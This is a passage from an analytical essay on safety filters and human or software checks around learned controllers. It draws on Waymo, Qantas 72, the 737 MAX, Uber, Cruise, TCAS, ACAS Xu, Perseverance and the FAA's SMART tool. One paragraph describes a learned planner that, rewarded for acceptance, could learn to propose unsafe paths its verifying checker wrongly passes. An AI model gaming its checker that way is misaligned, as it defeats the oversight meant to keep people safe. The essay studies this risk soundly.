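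Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, reported that Waymo cars stopped mid-ride. Videos showed several standing in the street with their hazard lights flashing. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut also disrupted mobile phone networks, and raised the possibility that cars had lost contact with the people who help them remotely. Waymo's account mentions only a backlog of requests for remote help. Both explanations could be true, and a stopped car would look the same in either case.

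Waiting for an answer from remote staff is a sensible fallback for one car, but it can fail suddenly when many cars in a fleet need help at once. Suppose the staff can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive five, so no car waits long. If a power cut raises demand to 30 requests a minute, the queue grows by ten every minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request takes 15 minutes to reach the front. Tests of individual cars would not reveal this delay, because it depends on how many other cars are asking.

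This was a common-cause failure across a fleet, because one power cut sent many cars to the same fallback at the same time. A stopped car is safe only under rules that consider each car alone, such as a rule that it must not hit anything. Those rules do not cover the harm Axios points out, that hundreds of stationary robotaxis could block emergency routes after an earthquake or a fire.

Waymo eventually paused its service and commanded its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to their depots in batches. Parking at the roadside was a better minimal risk condition than stopping in a traffic lane, but it required a free space, a car that could still drive to it and, for a fleet-wide command, a working connection.

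Waymo's remedy gives the learned driver more control. The company introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was small. It has now decided to send the cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". Fewer requests should mean shorter queues, but when a car misjudges a junction, a person will also be less likely to check its decision. Alternatives include hiring enough staff for a city-wide emergency, or requiring cars to park before asking for help when the queue is long.

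### Separating the filter's share from the crash rate

*ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) covers more than 170 million miles that Waymo's fleet drove without a human driver up to December 2025. Compared with an average human driver over the same distance in the same cities, the fleet had between 82 and 92 percent fewer crashes in each of three categories: crashes with an airbag deployment, with an injury, and with a serious injury or worse.

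These are the company's own figures, and they describe the combined effect of the learned driver, the validation layer, the sensors, the maps, the remote staff and Waymo's choice of where to operate. The validation layer could have contributed almost everything or almost nothing. For example, if human drivers would have had 170 crashes of some kind over this distance and Waymo's cars had 29, the reduction would be 83 percent. Without the validation layer, the learned driver might have had 30 crashes, or it might have had 300. The published result would be the same, but in the second case a fault in the validation layer would make the cars far more dangerous than human drivers.

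The categories also leave out some harms. Jones (2025), in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, links the company's December 2025 disclosure to several incidents in which its cars killed pets. A collision with a cat would normally fall outside the categories because it would deploy no airbag and injure no person. Waymo also keeps retraining its driving system, so successive versions drove the 170 million miles, and the newest version drove only some of them.

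Counting how often the checker rejects a path would only partly show how many crashes it prevents, because a learned driver revises its plan many times on each trip and might have corrected a rejected path a moment later without help. Auto GCAS largely avoids this ambiguity by waiting until an alert pilot would have acted. Waymo could reduce it by replaying each rejection in a simulator with the checker switched off and counting the crashes, which would estimate how many the checker prevented. Replaying the real crashes that followed a rejection in the same way would estimate how many the checker may have caused. Both estimates would depend on how realistically the simulated traffic reacted, so engineers would want to test the simulator against real near misses first.

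## Accidents in which a protective function failed or did harm

Accident investigators can often determine what a protective function did in a single event, because they reconstruct second by second what it measured and commanded. Waymo's crash rates don't provide this detail about its filter.

The four cases below test the assumption that a protective mechanism works when needed and does little harm itself. However, none of them involved a formally proved safety filter around a learned controller. The two aircraft functions involved no learning. The two road vehicles used machine learning, but neither had a filter with a computed safe set and a supporting proof.

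### Qantas Flight 72

An aircraft's angle of attack is the angle between its wings and the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. The Airbus A330's flight control computers can lower the nose to prevent this. They have full authority over the control surfaces, and the pilots' commands pass through the computers.

Three separate units supply the computers with the angle of attack. In 2008 the computers normally used the average of units 1 and 2. If one of those two differed sharply from the other units, the computers used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds instead. The ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of Australia's transport accident investigator, calls this method very effective, but the method could not handle several false spikes from the same unit 1.2 seconds apart.

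On 7 October 2008, an A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet between Singapore and Perth with 315 people on board when one of its air data inertial reference units began to send occasional false values marked as valid. The autopilot disconnected, and the crew received many warnings, most of them spurious. Two minutes later, the unit sent spikes spaced so that the flight control computers' check missed them, and the computers pitched the nose down. The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously. A second, milder pitch-down followed within three minutes.

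The other two units worked normally throughout, so the computers had enough information to avoid this. If they had used the middle of the three readings, as in the earlier example of the car's distance sensors, they would have ignored spikes from a single unit. Unit 1's self-tests could not detect the fault. Shutting the unit down would also have ended the false data, but Airbus gave crews a procedure for this fault only after the accident.

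Airbus then redesigned how the computers process angle of attack, and the unit's manufacturer improved the self-tests. Investigators never established what triggered the fault. They thought a software bug or electromagnetic interference was unlikely, and they could not determine whether a high-energy particle had struck a chip.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the 737 MAX handle like earlier 737s when its nose was pointing too high (Creedy, 2019, *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*). MCAS did this by changing the trim, the setting that holds the nose up or down without pressure on the controls.

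MCAS could activate repeatedly, so a limit on each activation did not limit the total change in trim. Suppose each activation moves the trim 2 units nose-down, which is within the limit, and the pilots restore 1.5 units before the next one. After ten cycles, the aircraft is 5 units out of trim.

The 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX made the nose appear too high, and MCAS kept pushing it down. The crew lost control, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A summary of Indonesian accident investigator KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) identifies the faulty sensor as MCAS's only source of data. In March 2019, a false reading from one sensor activated MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines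 737 MAX, which also crashed, killing 157 people.

Comparing the two sensors would have revealed the fault. The Lion Air aircraft had shown similar problems on its previous flight. According to KNKT, the record of the defect was incomplete and the fault remained. The Jakarta Post (2019) reported that the investigators also found that there was too little information on how to deal with such a failure.

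In its statement on the Indonesian report, Boeing said that MCAS now turns on only if both sensors agree, activates only once in response to false data, and is limited so that pilots can override it with the control column. MCAS is therefore unavailable when the sensors disagree, but pilots can fly the aircraft without it.

### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo controlled by Uber's experimental driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had two functions that could brake in an emergency. Volvo's factory system warns the driver of an imminent collision, then brakes if the driver does not respond. Uber's software could also brake, and a person sat in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed.

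Neither function had the authority it needed. Uber disabled Volvo's system whenever Uber's own system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands, according to the US accident investigator's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019). Uber's software could brake at up to 7 m/s², although the car could reach about 9 m/s² on that road, and it could increase its braking by no more than 5 m/s² each second.

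If preventing a collision required more than these limits allowed, the software suppressed braking for one second. Uber wanted to avoid violent braking for false alarms, and the pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. If the permitted braking still could not prevent the collision after that second, the car sounded an alert and slowed only gradually, rather than braking as hard as permitted to make the impact less severe.

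The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software changed its classification of her several times, between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle. With each change, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path across the road. It was also not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact and then suppressed braking for one second. The car was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit her.

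Besides the pause, Uber's limit on how quickly braking force could build up was a problem. When the pause began, the car was travelling at 43 mph, about 22 m from the point of impact. By a rough calculation, braking immediately within Uber's limits would have brought the car to that point at about 35 mph. With the faster build-up that Uber later allowed, the speed would have been about 23 mph, and the car would have had roughly a third of the kinetic energy it had at 39 mph.

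The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The operator had been streaming a video on her phone and looked back at the road only about a second before impact. The software did not alert her when it began to suppress braking. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

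Volvo's disabled system might have prevented the death too. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's path with the system switched on. In 17 of them, the car slowed enough for her to move out of its way, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. However, the simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the real car was going slightly faster than 43 mph, the system's upper limit for responding to pedestrians. A British research organisation repeated the scenario on a closed course with a crash dummy at the car's actual speed, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

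Uber changed its radars' frequency so that it could keep Volvo's system on. It removed the one-second pause, allowed the software to brake to reduce the severity of a crash, and made it keep an object's earlier positions when the classification changed. It also put a second person back in each car. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, down from 45 mph before the crash.

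### The Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors (GM), designed its cars to reach a minimal risk condition after a collision. Depending on the type of collision, the software could order an emergency stop or make the car pull over to the outermost lane. It could move the car again without approval from remote staff.

The most detailed account of how this went wrong is unofficial. It comes from a report that Cruise (2024) commissioned from a law firm and filed with a California regulator, along with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The law firm's clients included both Cruise and GM (Smith, 2024). *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) merges the timelines in the two documents and advises readers to assume that both present the company as favourably as possible.

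On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. She landed 0.78 seconds before the Cruise car hit her. Braking the moment she landed would barely have avoided the impact, but the Cruise car's software sent its first braking command about half a second later. The car ran over her and stopped.

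The car's own body partly hid her from its lidar, and the software had lost track of her exact position. The software registered a side collision, which called for pulling over instead of an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, so it should have been able to stay there, but an error in its map made that position appear unacceptable. The car would have stayed still if either the collision type or the map had been correct.

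About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the car moved off again with the woman underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already moving. One of the car's cameras showed her legs the whole time, but the software never classified or tracked them. The car stopped because her body made a wheel slip, which triggered a check for mismatched wheel speeds. Without that check, it might have dragged her for up to 100 feet. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would not have driven on without finding out what had happened.

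California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, accusing the company of failing to disclose the dragging. Cruise then recalled 950 vehicles. Koopman argues that after a collision a car should not move until the position of every vulnerable road user is clear, including anyone underneath the car. He suggests that intense public criticism of Cruise for cars that stopped and blocked traffic may have led to the hasty design.

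### What carries over to learned controllers

A safety filter for a learned controller could fail in each of these ways. The A330 accident shows that redundant sensors are not enough if the software that compares them is flawed. The flaw depended on the timing of the false readings, so a test with a constant error would not have exposed it. Engineers therefore have to verify the comparison software against intermittent faults, as part of the filter.

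Both aircraft functions also had enough authority to do serious harm when their data were wrong. A filter can satisfy the invariance theorem and still throw passengers against the ceiling, as the intervention on the A330 did, if the engineers' list of failure states includes stalls and crashes but not sudden movements that injure people. Engineers can limit the filter's commands, including their total effect over time, but a weaker filter can rescue the vehicle from fewer states. Boeing could resolve this conflict by letting pilots override MCAS, but engineers cannot give a learned controller that power over its filter.

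Uber's software had the opposite fault. It lacked the authority to act in the worst emergencies, when even slowing the car somewhat might have saved a life, and left the response to a person who was not watching. A filter with no backup command for such emergencies would fail in the same way. Advice to an attentive person can also fail. Over Überlingen in 2002, one crew followed an air traffic controller instead of their collision-avoidance system.

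The Cruise accident shows that stopping a vehicle does not always end the danger. Many filters use a stationary vehicle as their terminal safe state, but this car moved again almost immediately because its software had misidentified the collision. A latched filter could have kept the car still, but it would have needed a person's confirmation before releasing it, because the error came from the car's own sensors and map.

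### How far the defenders' reply holds

Defenders of safety filters can reply that these accidents show that particular protective functions were poorly designed and checked, but do not refute the principle of using one. This reply is convincing for Tempe, which is better evidence for safety filters than against them. Uber removed an independent protection and restricted its own, and the later tests suggest that a simple braking system would have helped.

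The reply also largely holds for the 737 MAX, since designers could have foreseen that a single sensor might fail. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) reports that the Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, with Boeing as the catalyst, and that the crash would not have happened without the other factors. This spreads the blame beyond the design of MCAS, but it also makes the principle harder to apply, because a filter in service depends on sensor repairs and operator instructions that a proof about its software does not cover.

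A simple rule would have prevented the dragging in the Cruise accident, namely that after any impact the car must stay still until a person has checked. The car registered an impact, so it could have followed this rule without recognising that a woman was underneath. But the same rule would leave cars standing in traffic after minor bumps, and requests for human help can pile up, as they did during San Francisco's power cut. Designers have to judge how to weigh the harm from stopped cars against the risk of dragging someone, because no proof can settle that question.

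The A330 accident is the hardest case for the defenders. Airbus had developed the software in 1991 and 1992 with peer reviews, a safety assessment, tests and simulations, none of which revealed the gap. According to the ATSB, the accident was still within the probability that the certification rules allowed for an event that severe. A formal proof might have revealed the gap, because a verification tool can check every possible timing of the spikes. But engineers would first have had to model repeated false readings marked as valid, and the ATSB found that the design process had not fully considered frequent spikes.

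If defenders called every protective function that fails "poorly designed", no accident could count against their principle. They need to specify beforehand what good design and checking require, and accept failures that occur even when those requirements are met as evidence against the principle. The A330 accident occurred despite the ordinary design and checking methods of its time. It weakens the premise that engineers can verify the smaller mechanism to the level required, at least when they rely on reviews and tests, but it does not show that restricting a learned controller is a mistake.

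### What accident reports leave out

Each of these four cases is here only because something went wrong, so they cannot show how often protective functions do harm. If the A330's computers lower the nose in time to prevent a stall, no accident investigation follows. The ATSB knew of only one pitch-down from this design flaw in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the similar A340. The true rate is therefore probably below about one in 6 million hours, at 95 percent confidence.

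To weigh that harm against the benefit, we would need to know how many stalls the computers prevented over the same period. Nobody died on Flight 72, so preventing even one fatal crash in those 28 million hours would outweigh the accident. The US Air Force can make a better comparison for the F-16's ground-collision system, which also records its successes.

Harmless failures are missing from accident records too. The same unit on the same A330 had produced false spikes in 2006, and a unit on another Qantas A330 did so in December 2008, but neither event disturbed the flight. A count of accidents alone would therefore include one case of the fault instead of three, and would understate how often the computers had to handle bad data.

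The benefits of holding a protective function back are just as hard to see. Uber's test cars had 37 earlier crashes and incidents in automated mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. Needless hard braking can cause such crashes, so Uber had reason to worry about false alarms. To find out whether the one-second pause prevented more harm than it caused, Uber would have had to record every pause and work out what immediate braking would have done each time.

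## Learned components that only advise

An advisory component's output takes effect only if a person or a verified program adopts it, so such a component could not have thrown Flight 72's passengers against the ceiling on its own. For the same reason, good advice cannot prevent harm unless the person or program acts on it.

A person who receives advice from a learned component may notice information the component lacks, such as a voice on the radio, but may also react late, ignore good advice or accept bad advice. Verified software that receives the advice runs the same checks every time, within a known time limit, but only the checks its engineers wrote.

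### How TCAS works out its advice

Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) as a last defence against mid-air collisions. It involves no learning, but it has the best record of how pilots respond to urgent advice from a machine. It works as follows:

1. TCAS queries the transponders of nearby aircraft about once a second to find their distance, altitude and closing speed.
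2. It divides distance by closing speed to estimate the time to closest approach. Between 20 and 48 seconds before that point, depending on altitude, it issues a traffic advisory, which only points out the other aircraft.
3. Between 15 and 35 seconds before, if the aircraft would also pass too close vertically, it issues a resolution advisory (RA), an instruction to climb, descend or limit vertical speed.
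4. To choose the RA, it predicts how much separation a climb and a descent would each produce. It generally prefers the direction that gives more, and then the mildest manoeuvre that gives enough.
5. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units exchange messages so that they choose opposite directions.

The prediction in step 4 needs a model of the pilot. International standards assume that the pilot starts to respond within five seconds and accelerates the aircraft up or down at a quarter of g. An aircraft in level flight needs another 3.1 seconds to reach the usual target of 1,500 feet per minute. This figure comes from *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, a 2022 report by Michalski and Drozdowski for Eurocontrol, Europe's air traffic management organisation.

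Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same altitude, 25 seconds from closest approach, and TCAS instructs one crew to climb and the other to descend.

| What the crews do | Vertical separation at closest approach |
|---|---|
| Both follow after 5 seconds | About 920 feet |
| Both follow after 10 seconds | About 670 feet |
| One follows after 5 seconds, the other stays level | About 460 feet |
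| Both descend after 5 seconds | None |

### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL Boeing 757 cargo plane were at the same altitude on crossing paths near Überlingen in southern Germany. The air traffic controller noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend only 43 seconds before the planes collided. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

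The Boeing's crew followed TCAS. The Tupolev's crew kept descending, and the controller, who did not know what TCAS had advised, repeated his instruction. The collision killed 71 people (Fortune, 2015).

The aircraft would probably have missed each other if both crews had followed TCAS, or if the Tupolev had descended as the controller instructed while the Boeing stayed level. The German investigators found that the rules on which advice to follow were incomplete and partly contradictory. IATA, the airlines' trade association, now tells crews to follow an RA even against a controller's instruction. A later version of TCAS is also better at recognising when both aircraft are climbing or both are descending, and reversing its advice in response.

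Under this rule, TCAS has more authority than the word "advisory" suggests. Crews may still decline an RA if they judge the manoeuvre unsafe, but they are no longer supposed to weigh it against the controller's instructions.

### How often crews follow the advice

Crews follow TCAS much less reliably than the rule implies. Michalski and Drozdowski examined 1,176 initial resolution advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, using radar recordings from about nine million flight hours over the busiest part of Europe. They judged the crews' responses in two ways.

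| Response | 8 seconds after the RA | 12 seconds after the RA |
|---|---|---|
| Strict method: required vertical speed reached | 37.9% | 55.1% |
| Lenient method: RA followed, allowing for reaction time and limited acceleration | 55.0% | 53.7% |
| Lenient method: right direction, but too slow or too weak | 31.4% | 28.4% |

The strict figure at eight seconds understates pilot compliance, because even a pilot who responds exactly as the standards assume needs 8.1 seconds to reach 1,500 feet per minute from level flight and would be counted as failing. By the lenient method, about 86 percent of crews were at least moving in the right direction after eight seconds. But compliance with instructions to climb or descend, which require the largest changes, never exceeded 33 percent by either method.

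An earlier Eurocontrol study, which Fortune reported, found that only about a quarter of pilots failed to take the correct action, rising to 36 percent for follow-up alarms. The large difference from the strict figure shows how much the measured compliance rate depends on how researchers define compliance.

Poor compliance rarely leads to a collision, partly because many RAs do not signal a real conflict. *What's going on up there?* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020) reports that about two-thirds are instructions to level off. TCAS often issues these when an aircraft climbs quickly towards its assigned altitude, a safe 1,000 feet below another. A pilot who knows this may see little need to hurry. The 2022 report nevertheless found that aircraft passed farther apart vertically when crews followed the RA correctly.

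The radar data do not show why crews did not comply, but inexperience may contribute. An RA occurred once every 6,567 flight hours, so a pilot who flies 700 hours a year would get one about every nine years. Some crews would have received no RA. In a two-week sample of 122,068 airline flights, TCAS was not operating on 1.4 percent and was set to give only traffic advisories on another 0.6 percent.

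More automation is one remedy. Airbus offers a function that helps crews fly an RA, and if the autopilot is engaged, it flies the manoeuvre. In the example with 25 seconds to go, responding immediately instead of after five seconds would gain about 125 feet per aircraft. An RA flown by the autopilot works much like the F-16's automatic recovery, which the pilot can interrupt.

Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, found that pilots fully complied with resolution advisories (RAs) in 68 percent of test runs. A training programme improved compliance, while changes to the traffic display made no significant difference. Automatic RAs increased full compliance overall, but the share of time in compliance fell sharply in climbs that crossed the other aircraft's altitude. Such a climb initially brings the aircraft closer together vertically, so a pilot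 might reasonably suspect an error and take over.

### Replacing the table with a neural network

TCAS follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. For its successor, ACAS X, engineers describe how aircraft and pilots are likely to behave and assign penalties to collisions, needless alerts and changes of advice. A computer then works backwards through possible encounters, much as in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, but it minimises the average penalty instead of planning for the worst case. The results are stored in a large table. In flight, the system looks up the current situation in this table and issues the advisory with the lowest expected penalty.

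ACAS Xu, the version for uncrewed aircraft, also advises turns. The table for an early prototype took up more than two gigabytes, too much for typical certified flight computers, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate it in less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 hidden units and scores five options: no manoeuvre, or a weak or strong turn to either side.

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) used these networks to demonstrate a new verification tool. They checked ten properties, each over a whole range of situations instead of a sample. One was that a network never scores "clear of conflict" as the best option when an intruder is close, directly ahead and approaching. The tool proved several of the properties for the networks tested and found inputs that violated others.

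This was an important early success for neural network verification, but the properties concerned single outputs. Aircraft can still collide after a series of individually reasonable turns. To rule that out, engineers must also model how both aircraft move after each advisory and what the network advises next.

In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) proved that some neural networks inspired by ACAS X avoid every collision if the aircraft respond to their advice within set limits. Looser limits allowed potentially unsafe encounters.

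Bak and Tran (2022) reported the opposite result for the early ACAS Xu networks, in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*. They found starting positions from which the aircraft collided with an intruder, even when sensors were perfect, the intruder flew straight and the aircraft followed every advisory immediately. The networks were a research prototype, so the result is weak evidence about the safety of ACAS Xu as later standardised. But it shows that a network can pass many checks on its individual outputs and still fail to prevent collisions.

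When a person carries out the network's advice, even a complete proof about the network must account for how that person responds. The European radar data show that prompt, full compliance is a weak assumption. A safety filter around a controller doesn't need this assumption because it acts directly on the command.

### When people trust advice too much

Pilots often under-respond to TCAS, but people who receive frequent and usually correct advice tend to rely on it too much. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice without checking it enough. The related problem of complacency is a failure to watch for what the automation misses.

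In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor gauges in a simplified flight task, some with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid missed an event, students using it responded 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without an aid. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed the recommendation about two-thirds of the time, even though reliable gauges contradicted it.

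Experts, like students, can be misled by wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists graded breast scans next to suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience gave the right grade about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, this fell to about 20 percent for the least experienced and 46 percent for the most experienced. Reading scans differs from steering a ship, but the study directly tests whether trained people catch a plausible error.

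*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found that, across 106 experiments in many fields, people with AI advice did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better at the task than the AI. If a ferry's network navigates better than its master, adding the master as a final check may reduce average performance, though it could still prevent rare disasters that the network would cause. Few of these experiments studied rare disasters.

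The form of the advice matters too. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* and found that more automation improved routine performance but made people worse at coping when it failed. The harm was greatest once the automation moved from interpreting information to choosing an action. A display that marks a rowing boat on the chart should therefore leave the master more alert than one that recommends a heading.

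Late takeover is a separate problem, because even a person who distrusts the automation needs time to act. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies in which drivers had to resume control, and found an average time of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers took longer when holding a phone or another device, and less time when the situation was urgent or they had already practised a takeover. The average doesn't show how long the slowest drivers took, and a driver who has grabbed the wheel may not yet understand the situation.

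### Measuring how much authority advice has

An advisory component has no formal control authority, so advice to a person ranks lowest on the scale of control authority. Its actual authority over dangerous decisions, however, is the share of its bad advice that takes effect.

The overall acceptance rate does not reveal this share. Suppose the ferry's network suggests 1,000 headings, ten of them dangerous, and the master accepts 990, or 99 percent. If he rejects the ten dangerous ones, he is a perfect check. If he rejects ten at random, the acceptance rate is the same, but nearly all the dangerous headings take effect and the network is effectively steering the ferry.

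To distinguish them, the ferry company could give masters deliberately bad advice in a simulator and count how often they accept it. Masters who expect a test would be more alert than on an ordinary crossing, so the company would need to mix a few errors into long, uneventful sessions. Regulators who grade systems by how people and AI share authority, as EASA's levels do, would need these measurements as well as a description of the design.

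Such a test would probably also show that a person is a much weaker safeguard than aviation's targets require. In the earlier ferry example, the network issued a hazardous command once in a hundred hours, and the filter was allowed to fail on only one in ten million of those commands. A master who caught 99 percent of them would do far better than the radiologists, but would still let one through every ten thousand hours.

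Requiring a person to approve a learned component's advice is a safeguard only if that person can check the advice and does so. CNN's *AI is learning to fly airplanes* describes a test flight in which software from Merlin Labs listened to a mock controller's instructions, and the aircraft turned to a new course after the test pilot said "Authorize". The pilot could check the heading against the instruction he had just heard. If he had approved out of habit, or had been unable to hear the controller, his approval would only have added a delay.

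Time pressure has the same effect as habit. A crew that has 25 seconds to avoid a collision cannot work out independently whether climbing is better than descending, so IATA's rule is that crews should respond without deliberating. This leaves the decision to TCAS, although the crew may still fail to carry it out.

### Advice to software that can refuse it

Verified software can check advice much faster than a person and never does so out of habit. On the ferry, a learned planner could propose a series of waypoints across the harbour, and a conventional planner could handle them like this:

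1. It joins the waypoints with a path that the ferry can follow, given its speed and turning circle.
2. It checks the whole path against the charted depth and the positions of other vessels, and confirms that the ferry could stop safely from every point.
3. If every check passes, it adopts the path, and a conventional autopilot steers along it.
4. If any check fails, it keeps the previous path and waits for another proposal. If that path is about to run out, it steers to a place where the ferry can hold position.

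This arrangement resembles a predictive safety filter, but the network never sends commands to the rudder. If the network stops responding, the ferry continues along a path that has already passed the conventional planner's check. The planner also has more time for each check, because it checks a route every few seconds or minutes instead of a command several times a second.

Like other filters, the conventional planner can miss a hazard that its chart, sensors or rules do not cover. For example, if its rules covered only vessels, it would approve a path through a swimming race, while a master who saw the swimmers would object.

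A further risk is that the conventional planner may accept an unsafe path if the learned planner proposes enough of them. Suppose the conventional planner wrongly accepts one in a thousand unsafe paths. If the learned planner submits a thousand different unsafe paths and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 63 percent. Training can increase this risk, because a network rewarded whenever the conventional planner accepts a path may learn to produce the kinds of path that the planner wrongly accepts. Engineers can limit the number of attempts and treat a long run of rejections as a fault in the network, but the best protection is a check proved correct for every path.

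### The Perseverance drives of December 2025

NASA used both human and software checks for the first AI-planned drives on another planet. It reported that its Perseverance rover drove 210 m on Mars on 8 December 2025 and 246 m on 10 December, following waypoints from Anthropic's Claude, a language model that can also interpret images.

Human planners normally study images of the terrain and place waypoints no more than about 100 m apart. For these drives, the model analysed orbital images and terrain slope data, identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and proposed a continuous path. It built the path from ten-metre segments, revised it and wrote the commands in the rover's command language, according to *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, an account by Anthropic, the model's developer.

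Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory then ran the commands through a virtual replica of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables, before sending them to Mars. The simulation tested whether the commands were compatible with the rover's flight software and predicted where the rover would go.

The engineers also reviewed the route and made what Anthropic calls minor changes. In one narrow corridor, ground-level images that the model had not seen showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly than the orbital images did, so the rover's drivers adjusted the route there. Sand can trap a rover permanently, as it did the earlier rover Spirit in 2009.

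The drivers' check was useful because they had plenty of time, years of experience with the task, and information that the model lacked. The radiologists, by contrast, looked at the same scan that the AI system had supposedly read.

The rover's AutoNav software kept some control over the drives. It steers around obstacles between waypoints, and NASA's animation of the second drive shows the rover evaluating several paths as it moves. In general, AutoNav rejects paths that appear too steep or too rough, and stops the drive if it finds no acceptable path. It could therefore keep the rover from driving over a boulder that the planners had missed. NASA does not say how much of the two drives ran under this check, or whether AutoNav rejected any paths. AutoNav also assesses only the ground near the rover, so it could not have judged whether the route as a whole was good.

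Two successful drives are weak evidence about how often the model makes dangerous mistakes. Even if the drives were independent, two successes would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 78 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The number and seriousness of the drivers' corrections over many plans would be better evidence. Anthropic reports that the engineers expect to halve planning time. They would lose that gain if they had to redo the analysis to check it, and they could become complacent if they stopped looking closely.

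### Decision aids for pilots and air traffic

The US Air Force and Stanford University have tested a cockpit assistant that searches manuals and emergency procedures on an iPad and returns guidance within seconds. According to FlightGlobal, 24 test pilot students flew a Learjet 25 through safety scenarios with and without the assistant, and researchers used a simulator for failures too dangerous to attempt in the air. The researchers measured workload, decision-making and the ability to diagnose ambiguous failures, and were still analysing the results in January 2026.

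Comparing the same task with and without the assistant is a good way to test whether it helps when it is right. To measure automation bias, the researchers would also need scenarios in which it is wrong. Such errors are realistic. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), which tested language-model agents on emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit, reports two recurring problems. Agents left out steps when they repeated a task, and they sometimes followed general knowledge of aviation where the handbook for the specific aircraft required something else.

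A pilot may find a missing step harder to notice than a wrong one, because the steps shown can all be correct when one is missing. An assistant that only summarises a page of the manual saves more time than one that also displays the original, but it removes the pilot's easiest way to check for omissions.

In air traffic management, the main dispute concerns Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began using on a limited basis around Washington on 21 September 2026. SMART combines about 200 streams of data, including weather and traffic, to predict congestion and suggest more efficient routes. Before the launch, Daleo (2026) reported in *FAA’s AI-Powered Air Traffic Management System Could Debut in September* that its predictions range from hours to six months ahead. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft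 apart.

*FAA Must Pause Use of AI-Based SMART ATC System, Lawmakers Say* (Daleo, 2026) reports that 25 Democratic lawmakers asked the FAA to pause use of SMART in a letter dated 9 October. They complained that they had seen no safety evaluation and that controllers and their union had no part in the design, testing or training. A second letter asked Congress's audit office to investigate. FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace* quotes the concern in that letter that SMART could interfere with controllers' decisions or "hallucinate safety-critical information".

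The FAA extended SMART to all 22 of its en route control centres on 10 November, 50 days into a planned 90-day validation period, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation*. At a hearing on 1 December, FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford said that airlines were testing SMART to find better routes for their flight plans, and that it ran separately from the systems controllers use. He said that SMART could have helped planners avoid a case in which 19 flights had to divert from a Washington airport because a storm moved faster than the FAA's weather data showed. He named no benchmarks when asked which ones justified the expansion.

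If Bedford's description is accurate, a single bad suggestion from SMART is unlikely to cause a collision, because an airline has hours to reject it and a controller still separates the aircraft. But bad advice to many airlines at once could send too many flights through the same airspace and overload the controllers there. Representative Rick Larsen doubted the description, and said that the main labour groups were telling Congress the opposite of what the FAA had said.

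The FAA could settle much of this by publishing how many suggestions SMART makes, how often people reject them, and how people respond to deliberate errors in a simulator.

### How much time advice needs

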